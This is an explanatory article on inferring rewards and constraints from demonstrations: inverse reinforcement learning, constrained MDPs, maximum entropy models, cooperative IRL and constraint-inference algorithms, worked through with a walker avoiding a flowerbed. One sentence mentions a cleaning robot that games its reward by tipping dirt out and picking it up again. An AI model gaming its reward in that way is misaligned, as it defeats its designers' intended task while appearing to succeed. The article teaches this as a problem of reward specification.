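# Inferring constraints and inferring preferences from demonstrations

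## Rewards, constraints and demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine acquires a skill, or knowledge about a task, by observing a person or another agent that already performs it. The one observed is called the demonstrator, or the "expert" in papers that assume skill. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), estimates what a demonstrator wants and represents it as a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens. Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), estimates what a demonstrator treats as off limits. Both compare what the demonstrator did with what they could have done instead, so both need some theory of how the demonstrator chooses. In AI alignment, reward inference is part of value learning, which aims to have a machine learn what people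 value, from behaviour and other evidence, so that it can act on it.

### Choosing with and without limits

To illustrate these terms, suppose a walker wants to reach a gate. Route A cuts across a flowerbed and has length 2, route B follows the path and has length 4, and route C goes the long way round and has length 6.

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (where the walker stands), actions (which way to step), and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action alone. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Following a policy from a starting point produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurs. If the walker's reward is −1 for each unit of distance, the total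 reward is −2 for A, −4 for B and −6 for C. The best policy for that reward alone takes A.

Many problems have no natural end, so a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. Discounting deals with this by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward seven steps away counts for a little under half its value. A walk to a gate ends soon, so the example sets γ to 1, which means no discounting.

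A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions to a Markov decision process. A cost function, like a reward function, assigns a number to each action in each state, and each cost has a budget, an upper limit on its expected total. In the notation below, r is the reward, c is the cost, b is the budget, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

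| Markov decision process | Constrained Markov decision process |
|---|---|
| Find the policy that maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] | Find the policy that maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b |

These are the two forward problems, which start from a reward, with or without constraints, and end in behaviour. Suppose crossing the flowerbed costs 1 and the walker has a budget of 0.1, or one crossing in ten walks on average. The best policy then takes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Its expected length is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8, and it uses up the budget exactly. The walker has to randomise to get this result. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas in some CMDPs every optimal policy is random.

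A policy's occupancy measure lists how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Its expected cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards.

### Three kinds of restriction

A hard constraint is a set of states or actions that may never occur. For example, someone with a severe peanut allergy rules out any dish containing peanuts, however good it tastes. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a hard constraint by deleting the forbidden actions from those available in each state. This can leave a state with no actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, any action that leads to that state must then be deleted too, and the process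 repeats backwards until there is nothing left to delete.

Scobee and Sastry illustrate this with a generic model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The speed limit on one road forbids driving above 100 km/h, and one engine cannot accelerate the car at more than 4 m/s². They treat both the law and the engine's limit as constraints missing from the generic model. This is convenient for prediction, but a "constraint" in this literature may therefore be something the agent is unable to do rather than a norm that anybody holds.

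A budget constraint limits the expected total of some cost, so the cost may arise, but not too often. A commuter whose employer tolerates an average of one late arrival a month can risk a tight connection occasionally, but not routinely. A hard constraint is the limiting case. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, any chance of a violation would push the expected total above the limit, so violations must have zero probability. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A constraint is hard if its threshold is the lowest achievable cost, usually zero, while a higher threshold lets some trajectories exceed it provided that others stay far enough below.

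A penalty is a negative term in the reward, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. A driver who resents a motorway toll still pays it when the motorway saves an hour, and nothing limits how many tolls the driver may run up. A budget does set a limit. If a commuter has a budget for lateness, lateness within it carries no penalty, but no gain justifies a routine that exceeds it.

Which of these a designer wants depends on the harm. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, give the case of an autonomous vehicle, which has to avoid collisions altogether and must not treat them as one more expense. (The word "soft" is a trap here. Liu and colleagues use it for budget constraints, Scobee and Sastry for penalties.)

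### Working backwards from behaviour

In reward inference, the observer looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would have been a good choice. In constraint inference, the observer usually starts with a nominal reward, which the demonstrator supposedly pursues before any unknown constraints are considered, and looks for restrictions that would explain why the demonstrator did not earn more of it.

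Chou and colleagues describe inferring constraints and inferring preferences as complementary, since each takes as given what the other infers. Taking the reward as given is a simplification. Liu and colleagues say the reason for it is that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and fixing one makes the other easier to infer.

The practical reason to learn from demonstrations is that neither a reward nor a set of safety rules is easy to write down in full. A reward function for driving, for example, has to specify the trade-offs between speed, comfort, clearance and everything else a driver cares about. Abbeel and Ng argued in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that people who can show how to drive may be unable to state these trade-offs. A reward that leaves something out can also produce very bad behavior. If a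 cleaning robot is rewarded only for the dirt it picks up, it scores best by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again.

Control engineers had met the difficulty much earlier. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, describe designers who had a program that would return the optimal controller for any performance index. The designers tried one index after another until the controller looked right, so they were relying on their own judgement and using the index as little more than a way to adjust the controller. Obermayer and Muckler also objected that an index has to be a single number, while even simple systems can perform well or badly in several respects at once.

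Some rules are easier to state than trade-offs, but others are hard to specify because they depend on the situation. For example, Liu and colleagues observe that the gap a driver should leave when merging onto a motorway can shrink in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but has to grow in fast, sparse traffic and bad weather. A fixed distance would be wrong most of the time. Chou and colleagues add that when a robot performs many tasks, it can be impractical for a user to program every constraint.

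A simpler way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, fits a direct mapping from states to actions, treating the demonstrator's action in each state as correct. It needs no hypothesis about what the demonstrator wants or avoids, so it does not explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and this has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues note that a small error can take the copied policy away from the states the demonstrator visited, where its next action is likely to be worse, so errors compound. They also note that a copied policy is hard to transfer to an environment that works differently.

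Lindner and colleagues use a driving example to show what an explanation of the demonstrations might add. Some drivers turn left at a junction and others turn right, but all of them stay in lane and keep their distance. A machine that needs to go straight on has no demonstration to copy, but if it had identified the shared rules, it could combine them with the new goal. This helps only if the explanation is correct. A wrong reward or constraint also produces definite instructions for situations that nobody demonstrated.

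### Where the two problems came from

Researchers studied the inverse problem before it became a topic in machine learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took a control law as given and asked for every performance index under which it would be optimal. He fully solved the problem for a narrow class of linear systems, those with constant coefficients, one control variable, measurable states and quadratic losses. Within a year, Obermayer and Muckler applied the same question to people. They supposed that a human operator controlling a machine is optimising something, and tried to compute what. Their data were inconclusive, but they noticed that the question becomes trivial without restrictions on the answer, because even an unstable controller counts as optimal under a suitable loss function.

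Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell then analysed it for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), aiming both to teach machines skills and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They too found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, and proposed rules of thumb for picking one.

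Constraint learning developed in robotics, at first without rewards. In *Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments*, Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues (2007) had a system observe a person laying a table. The system had to separate orderings that the task requires (the fridge door opens before the milk comes out) from orderings that the person happened to choose. It first treated the whole observed order as required, then dropped each requirement that a later demonstration violated. After four demonstrations, it had correctly learned that the plate, fork and cup can be placed in any order.

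Other roboticists looked for geometric restrictions, such as a cup that must stay upright or an axis that must stay parallel to another. In *Learning Object Orientation Constraints and Guiding Constraints for Narrow Passages*, Li and Berenson inferred such restrictions from a single demonstration by sampling the space around the demonstrated movement. In *C-LEARN*, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah (2017) described a common approach, which was to collect several demonstrations and suspect a constraint wherever they varied little. They objected that the resulting models could not guarantee that a robot would keep strictly to a plane or an axis, and designed their own system to choose from a catalogue of explicit geometric constraints. Low variation is also ambiguous, since people repeat themselves out of habit or because one way is plainly the best.

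Chou and colleagues added the demonstrator's objective to constraint inference. If a competent demonstrator did not use a method that would have served that objective better and broken no known rule, that is evidence of a rule the observer does not yet know. Constraint inference thus came to depend, as reward inference does, on the options the demonstrator passed up.

### Ten walks to the gate

Suppose someone watches the walker on ten days. The observer knows the three routes and their lengths, and assumes that the reward is the negative of the route's length. The walker takes B on all ten days.

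Judged by length alone, the walker makes the same mistake on all ten days, walking two extra units each time. The flowerbed may be out of bounds, under a park rule or the walker's own. Or the walker may only dislike trampling flowers, enough to accept two extra units of walking but possibly not four. The walker may also have a budget that allows occasional crossings, since someone who crosses the flowerbed on one day in ten, at random, will still produce ten B's in a row about 35 per cent of the time. If the flowers are irrelevant, the walker may enjoy the path, or may never have noticed the way through at A, in which case the observer is wrong about the choice set, the options among which the demonstrator was choosing.

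On the eleventh day, B floods. A walker who follows a rule against trampling flowers takes C, while one who only mildly dislikes trampling them may cut across A. A walker who never noticed A also takes C, but only because they don't know about A, which has no bearing on how they would treat other flowerbeds. What can the observer conclude from the ten walks along B, and what would they have to assume about the walker to conclude it?

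## How a preference is inferred from behaviour

The strictest assumption an observer can make about the walker is that they always take the route with the highest reward under their own preferences. Ten walks along B then rule out every reward that puts A or C above B. A reward of minus the route's length would put A first, so the walker's reward must contain something else. Suppose the walker also loses d for each crossing of the flowerbed, with d measured in units of walking. Route A now earns −2 − d, while B still earns −4 and C −6. B is the only best route when d is greater than 2, so any dislike of the flowerbed above that value would explain why an exactly optimal walker always takes B.

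### Making the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell turned this kind of check into a condition on rewards in a Markov decision process. A policy is optimal if the demonstrator could never gain, in any state, by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Write R for the list of rewards, one for each state, P for the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator follows the policy, and Pₐ for the same table when they take some other action a. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, gives the condition in this form:

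(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every other action a

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward that follows from each state under the policy. Multiplying that list by P gives the average value of the next state if the demonstrator does as usual, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the average if they deviate. The difference must never be negative. (The reward for the current state is the same either way, so it drops out.)

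The condition is linear in R, so solutions can be found efficiently by linear programming. But a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, since that reward makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and rewards that are small and zero in most states. These criteria are sensible ways to break ties, but the demonstrator's behaviour provides no evidence for them.

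Another option is to keep every reward that passes, a collection called the feasible set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn this set efficiently when the number of states is very large. They replace the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best policy under a given reward. For the walker, B falls short by 2 when d is 0, by 1 when d is 1, and by nothing once d reaches 2. A reward that almost explains the behaviour then counts as almost compatible, which is useful if the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes.

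### Matching features

A learner may be able to do as well as the demonstrator without finding the right reward. Abbeel and Ng show how in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The weights are unknown. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average, and its expected reward is those totals multiplied by the weights:

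expected reward = w · μ(policy)

If the learner's feature expectations μ are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its expected reward is also within ε of the demonstrator's, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Matching the demonstrator's reward this closely therefore doesn't require the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may not recover them.

Suppose the walker's features are length and flowerbed crossings. The demonstrator averages 4 and 0, and only a policy of always taking B matches both. If the observer forgot about flowers and listed only length, a learner could take A on half its walks and C on the other half. It would also average 4 and so match the demonstrator, but it would trample the flowers half the time. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features leave out part of the true reward, the learner's loss is at most proportional to the largest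 error this causes in any state. This guarantee is useful when the omission is slight, but weak if the designer forgot something that matters a great deal.

### Allowing for noise

Feature matching doesn't determine which of the matching policies to choose, and assuming exact optimality fails when the demonstrator is inconsistent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) address both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They choose, from the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's features, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. This favours some trajectories over others only on the basis of their features. For example, if length is the only feature, each of the three routes gets a probability of one third, because that is the most even distribution with an average length of 4.

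The resulting distribution has a simple form. With a parameter β written out, it is:

P(trajectory) = exp(β × reward of trajectory) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β × reward) over all available trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A demonstrator who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational and is more likely to pick better options, but not certain to pick any particular one. The parameter β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach optimality. Ziebart and colleagues use no separate β, because doubling every reward weight has the same effect as doubling β. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a version with an explicit β for single actions, where the exponent contains the best total reward still obtainable after the action.

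Suppose the walker has β = 1 and a reward of minus length. The three exponentials are e⁻² ≈ 0.135, e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 and e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.002. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 87 per cent for A, 12 per cent for B and 2 per cent for C. The chance of choosing B ten times in a row is about one in two billion.

Could the observer have chosen the wrong β? Lowering it to 0 raises B's probability to a third, and no positive value does better, because A is always likelier than B while length is all that counts. Even at its best, this reward gives ten B's a chance of only about 1 in 59,000. The reward therefore needs another term, and the obvious candidate is the dislike d of crossing the flowerbed. With β still at 1, the figures become:

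| Dislike of the flowerbed, d | Chance of B on one walk | Chance of ten B's in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | about 1 in 2 billion |
| 2 | 47% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 79% | 9% |
| Very large | 88% | 28% |

Maximum likelihood means choosing the reward that gives the observed behaviour the highest probability. Here the probability keeps rising with d, because the walker never crossed the flowerbed and so did not show what would have made crossing worthwhile. It levels off at 28 per cent because a walker this unreliable would still sometimes take C. To get a finite answer, the observer has to favour moderate values, for example by adding a prior probability for each reward or a penalty on large weights. The fitting method that Ziebart and colleagues use in their experiments has an effect like that of such a penalty.

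To fit the model, the observer repeatedly compares the demonstrator's average for each feature with the average the current model predicts, and adjusts that feature's weight slightly in the direction of the difference. At d = 0 the model predicts 0.87 crossings a walk and the demonstrator made none, so the correction raises d. When the corrections reach zero, the model's feature averages match the demonstrator's, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about performance applies. If each action has only one outcome, the likelihood has no lower peaks where the fitting could get stuck.

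The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them all. They work backwards from the end, adding up at each state the exponentiated rewards of all the ways forward. They also explain why they assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. If two of three equally good routes share their opening stretch, a model that assigns probabilities action by action may split them evenly at the first fork, giving the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. Assigning probabilities to whole paths gives each route a third.

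The researchers tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 cabs over twelve weeks. They modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their starts and destinations. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route and 77.3 per cent for the action-by-action model. About 53 per cent of the real routes matched the prediction over at least nine tenths of their distance.

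The fitted reward therefore captured information about drivers that travel time did not. But it was tested on whether it predicted where drivers went, and a weight on left turns could pass that test even if the drivers didn't mind turning left and had merely learned their routes from colleagues who disliked it.

### A game between a reward and a policy

Abbeel and Ng match the demonstrator's features with a procedure that alternates between two steps. The first finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy tried so far by the widest possible margin. The second computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the policies tried. The procedure stops when the margin found in the first step is no larger than a small tolerance.

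The walker example illustrates the procedure, leaving aside the rescaling of features that the proofs require. Suppose the learner starts with A. The demonstrator's walks are two units longer than A and involve one fewer crossing, so the weights that best separate them reward length and penalise crossings, with a unit of length counting twice as much as a crossing. Those weights favour long walks so strongly that the best policy is C. The next weights must score the demonstrator above both A and C, and the widest margin comes from a penalty of 1 for each unit of length and 4 for each crossing. The best policy for those weights is B, which matches the demonstrator, so the procedure stops.

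A taste for long walks explained the walker's behaviour very poorly, but it exposed a difference between the learner and the demonstrator, which was all the procedure needed. The final charge of 4 comes from the preference for a wide margin, and a charge of 3 would have produced the same behaviour, so the 4 doesn't measure anything in the walker's head.

This is why one can read reward inference as a game in which one player picks rewards that separate the demonstrator from the learner, and the other picks a policy that closes the gap. The online post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward in Abbeel and Ng's procedure as a classifier that tells the demonstrator apart from every policy found so far, while the learner looks for a policy that the classifier cannot tell from the demonstrator. If the only goal is to imitate the demonstrator, one can skip finding the reward.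 *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* does this, using a class of possible costs only as a signal for training the policy directly.

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, made the game explicit. They pointed out that matching an expert's features means doing almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly." In their version, the learner chooses a policy to maximise its advantage over the demonstrator, and an opponent chooses the weights to minimise that advantage:

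v* = max over policies, min over weights, of [w · μ(policy) − w · μ(demonstrator)]

The weights add up to 1 and none may be negative, so the designer must say in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad. The learner can always keep the result at zero or above, because for any weights the opponent chooses, the optimal policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. Sometimes the learner can do better. For example, a walker who takes A on half their walks and C on the other half averages a length of 4 and half a crossing. A learner that takes B on five walks in six and A on the sixth averages a length of about 3.7 and a sixth of a crossing. This is better on both features, and so better under any weights, whereas feature matching would have reproduced the walker's averages.

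### Serving the person

The learner did better than the muddled walker only because someone had specified that distance and trampling are both bad. The walks alone did not show that the walker was making a mistake, since a person who liked variety might have walked the same way.

How much this matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and Abate distinguish using it to imitate an agent from using it to understand what the agent wants. An imitator can use a reward unrelated to the demonstrator's real motives, provided it leads to the right behaviour. Value learning needs the motives because it aims to serve the person, which can mean not doing what they did.

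A robot that guides the walker to the gate has to know whether the walker chose the extra two units of walking deliberately or made a mistake they would like to avoid. If the walker doesn't mind stepping on flowers and never noticed the way through at A, a good guide would point it out. If the walker avoids the flowerbed on principle, a good guide would lead them along B. A robot that only imitated the walker could take B in either case.

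The Boltzmann formula lets the learner treat some behaviour as error. Suppose the walker takes B nine times and C once. An observer who assumes that the walker always chooses optimally has to conclude that B and C are equally good, and so that the walker doesn't care about distance. On the Boltzmann model, with A ruled out by a very large d, odds of nine to one correspond to a β of about 1.1, which means that the walker does mind the distance and slipped once. That seems a better reading, but it assumes that C was a slip. If the walker took C to call on a friend, the detour was worth making and the observer has mistaken a preference for an error. The formula also can't separate how much the walker cares from how reliably they act on it, because only the product of β and the reward affects the odds. Skalse and Abate add that the real relation between people's preferences and their actions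 is far more complex than any of the standard models.

### When the demonstrator can teach

One remedy is to assume the person knows that a machine is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines value alignment as a cooperative game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but at the start only the human knows what it is.

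"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies one flaw in simply inferring a person's reward function and giving it to a robot, which is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning might correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. In the paper's cooperative game, the robot's objective is always to get the human what the human wants, and the robot learns what that is.

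The other flaw is that ordinary reward inference assumes the demonstrator is doing the task efficiently, as if no robot were there, and efficient behaviour often teaches the robot poorly. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to show it where the spare supplies are and explain what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long, even though neither makes the coffee any faster.

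At the start of the game, nature draws a starting state and a reward parameter θ from a distribution that both players know, and shows θ only to the human. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice, and collect the same reward. What the robot learns now will earn reward later, so the shared reward alone gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the best joint strategy the robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games in which two partners hold different information, though it can still be very hard.

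"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that a human who demonstrates as an expert would, ignoring the robot, is in general not using the best strategy. In one example, a robot has to learn which parts of a grid are valuable. An expert heads straight for the best spot, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. An instructive demonstrator visits both valuable areas, which earns less reward but teaches the robot more about the whole grid.

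The walker could do something similar by going up to the flowerbed, stopping at its edge and turning back to the path. The detour doesn't help the walker reach the gate, but a watching robot could learn from it that the walker knows about A and has decided against it, which it could not learn from ten efficient walks along B. A robot that expects efficiency would misread the detour and might infer that the walker likes the edge of the flowerbed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to expect people to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach.

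This depends on strong assumptions. The human must know θ, but someone unsure how much they mind trampled flowers has no settled value to convey. The best joint strategy also requires the two players to coordinate perfectly before the game begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would face uncertainty about its partner's strategy. A robot will misjudge the human's preferences if it mistakes an ordinary walk for a lesson, or the reverse.

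### Demonstrations and language models

Developers have recently applied reward inference to language models. They commonly train a model to be helpful by asking people which of two answers they prefer, fitting a reward to those choices, and training the model to score well on that reward. The people comparing answers don't need to write any, whereas a demonstration is an answer that someone wrote as an example of what the model should produce.

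The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes comparisons as noisy, ambiguous and expensive to collect, and notes that they can raise privacy concerns when annotators see the data. It credits Sun and van der Schaar (2024) with an alternative, Alignment from Demonstrations, which learns the reward from expert answers. The workshop paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* introduces this approach and reports strong results on tasks that test whether answers are helpful and harmless.

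The method is a game between a reward and a policy, which here is the language model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes training the reward to distinguish expert demonstrations from the model's own text, while the model learns to produce text that the reward cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. It also notes that when a model simply copies the demonstrations, its shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length.

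*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) reports that a model trained this way, on demonstrations alone, improved on existing alignment baselines on a public benchmark for reward models and on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. This is evidence that written answers can partly replace comparisons, but weaker evidence that the reward represents what the writers valued. A reward trained to distinguish human answers from a model's own can depend on any difference between them, including habits of phrasing that the writers never thought about and that don't matter to readers.

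## How a constraint is inferred from behaviour

Constraint inference starts when a demonstrator seems to make a mistake, earning less of the nominal reward than they could have. It keeps the reward fixed and explains the behaviour by ruling out some of the options the demonstrator seemed to have, whereas reward inference would change the reward until the behaviour made sense.

The demonstrator wanted reward but passed up an option that would have given more reward and that broke no rule the observer knew about. That option must therefore have broken a rule the observer did not know about. For example, the walker wants a short route but takes B, although A is two units shorter, so A must be off limits.

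To argue this way, the observer has to know the reward, or they could not say that A pays more. They have to know where each action leads, or they could not say that A reaches the gate. They also have to trust the demonstrator's competence, because a careless walker might take B for no reason at all. (The argument also supposes that the walker knew about A and was free to take it.)

### Searching for better options

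Chou and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm for robots. Their observer knows the cost the demonstrator is minimising, how the robot moves, the limits on its controls, and where each task starts and ends. For each demonstration, the algorithm searches for trajectories that respect all these known limits and have a lower cost. If the demonstrator was optimal, every such trajectory must violate the unknown constraint.

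There are usually too many lower-cost trajectories to list, so the algorithm samples them using hit-and-run sampling, which treats a whole trajectory as a single point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from a point inside the set of lower-cost trajectories, the algorithm picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set, and repeats. In the long run, the sampled points cover the set evenly.

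An observer who knows that a trajectory is unsafe may not know which part of it is unsafe. If route A is unsafe and crosses a strip of lawn, the flowerbed and some gravel, the observer learns only that at least one of these is off limits. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell a variable, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The variables for the cells on a demonstrated trajectory must add up to 0, and those on a trajectory that does better on the task objective than the demonstration must add up to at least 1. The researchers then find values that meet all these conditions by solving an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers.

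Demonstrations of other tasks narrow down the constraint. If the walker crosses the lawn and the gravel on another trip, only the flowerbed is left to explain why they avoided A. The algorithm can also alter one point of a demonstration and hold the rest fixed. If the altered trajectory achieves the demonstrator's objective better, the new point must be unsafe. If no solution remains when the algorithm marks a cell as safe, that cell is certainly unsafe.

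Chou and colleagues test how much the shorter trajectories add on a 5-by-5 grid, where the task is to cross by the shortest path while avoiding a hidden U-shaped region. There are 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. Without the shorter trajectories, one demonstration leaves 262,144 of these sets and four leave 256. With them, one demonstration leaves 11,648 and four leave 3. The last three cannot be told apart because no task has a shorter route through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

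The constraint can also be a limit on a property of the terrain, such as its slope. In another test, a robot crosses hilly ground and slips if the slope is too steep. Chou and colleagues gave the algorithm one safe trajectory and the slope at every point, and it recovered the steepest permitted slope exactly. Such a limit also applies to hills the robot has never visited.

The algorithm can establish with certainty that a particular point is unsafe only if every other point on the trajectory is known to be safe. The unsafe point must therefore lie within one step of safe ground, which is possible at the edge of a wide flowerbed but not in its middle. To infer that the middle is also unsafe, the observer needs a further assumption, for example that neighbouring cells tend to be alike.

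Real demonstrators are rarely optimal. Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration's cost to be up to 1 + δ times that of the best permitted trajectory. A trajectory is then certain to be unsafe only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. For the walker, B has a cost of 4 and A has a cost of 2. If δ is 0.5, the cut-off is about 2.7, so A must still be unsafe. If δ is 1, the cut-off is 2, which A does not fall below, so we could infer nothing about the flowerbed from any number of walks along B.

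A less drastic option is to assign each trajectory a probability of being unsafe. Chou and colleagues had people steer a simulated car around an obstacle, and they treated any trajectory with a cost more than 10 per cent lower than the demonstration's as certainly unsafe. For trajectories closer in cost to the demonstration, the assumed probability fell steadily, reaching zero at the demonstration's own cost. The error was the highest in any of their experiments, which they had expected because some of the assumed labels were bound to be wrong.

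### Ranking constraints by likelihood

The integer program finds constraints that fit the demonstrations, but several may fit equally well. Scobee and Sastry observe that Chou and colleagues' method can rank the candidates by a score but does not specify which score to use. They take their score from the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues.

A constraint C removes some trajectories from the model, and the rest keep their relative odds:

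P(trajectory | C) = exp(reward of trajectory) / Z(C) if C allows the trajectory, and 0 if it does not

Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over the trajectories that C allows. (Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward.) The probability of N independent demonstrations is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(demonstrations | C) = product of exp(reward) over the demonstrations / Z(C)ᴺ

The numerator depends only on the known reward and on what the demonstrator did, so it is the same for every constraint that permits all the demonstrations. Only Z(C) varies, and the demonstrations are most likely when Z(C) is smallest. A constraint reduces Z(C) most by removing the trajectories with the largest exponentials, which are the ones the observer most expected to see. The best constraint therefore removes the most probability from the nominal model without forbidding anything the demonstrator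 did.

Scobee and Sastry assume that every candidate constraint is equally probable before the demonstrations are seen. Under that assumption, the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely is also the most probable given the demonstrations.

If a constraint removes a share m of the nominal probability, each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely. With β at 1, the nominal model gives A a probability of 0.867. Forbidding A raises the probability of B from 0.117 to 0.881, which makes each walk about 7.5 times as likely and ten walks together about 570 million times as likely.

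The walker never took C either, but C had a probability of only 0.016, so forbidding it raises B's probability only from 0.117 to 0.119. Both A and C are missing from the ten walks, but only A's absence is surprising, and the method infers constraints from surprising absences. This is its main advance on older approaches, which treated little variation among demonstrations as a sign of a constraint.

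### Adding constraints one at a time

If any constraint were allowed, the one that scores best under the formula would forbid everything the demonstrator had not done, since that makes Z(C) smallest. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only simple candidates, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. Because a demonstrator may be subject to several constraints at once, they combine these candidates step by step.

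Finding the best combination is a maximum coverage problem, which is too hard to solve exactly at scale. The algorithm is therefore greedy, adding at each step the candidate that removes the most remaining probability without forbidding any demonstration. After two steps, it is guaranteed to have removed at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best possible pair. The guaranteed percentage falls with each further step, but never below about 63 per cent.

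The algorithm scores a candidate constraint using the probability that a trajectory violates it at least once. Ziebart and colleagues' method calculates how often a feature occurs on average, so it would count a trajectory three times if the trajectory entered the flowerbed three times. Scobee and Sastry adapt the calculation to count such a trajectory only once.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm stops when the best remaining candidate would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. This divergence measures how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the observed one, and is 0 when the two match. The probability of the whole set of demonstrations is a poor guide to when to stop, because it shrinks as the set grows.

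When every observed walk takes B, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of B's probability:

| Forbidden routes | Probability of B | KL divergence | Reduction from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 2.14 | – |
| A | 0.881 | 0.13 | 2.02 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

A threshold of 0.2 would forbid only A. A threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry chose for their main results, would also forbid C. A robot that had learned both constraints would have no way to reach the gate when B floods.

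More walks would probably prevent this error. A walker who avoids only the flowerbed and has a β of 1 takes C about one time in eight. Ten walks can easily include none along C, but a hundred would almost certainly include at least one, which is enough to rule out a constraint against C.

The same pattern appeared in Scobee and Sastry's simulated test. An agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by a short route, subject to hidden constraints on states, actions and features. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm inferred constraints one at a time, and they agreed with the true ones. More demonstrations reduced false positives, while a lower threshold increased them. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the observed behaviour closely but contained many constraints that did not exist, so a close match is weak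 evidence that the constraints are right.

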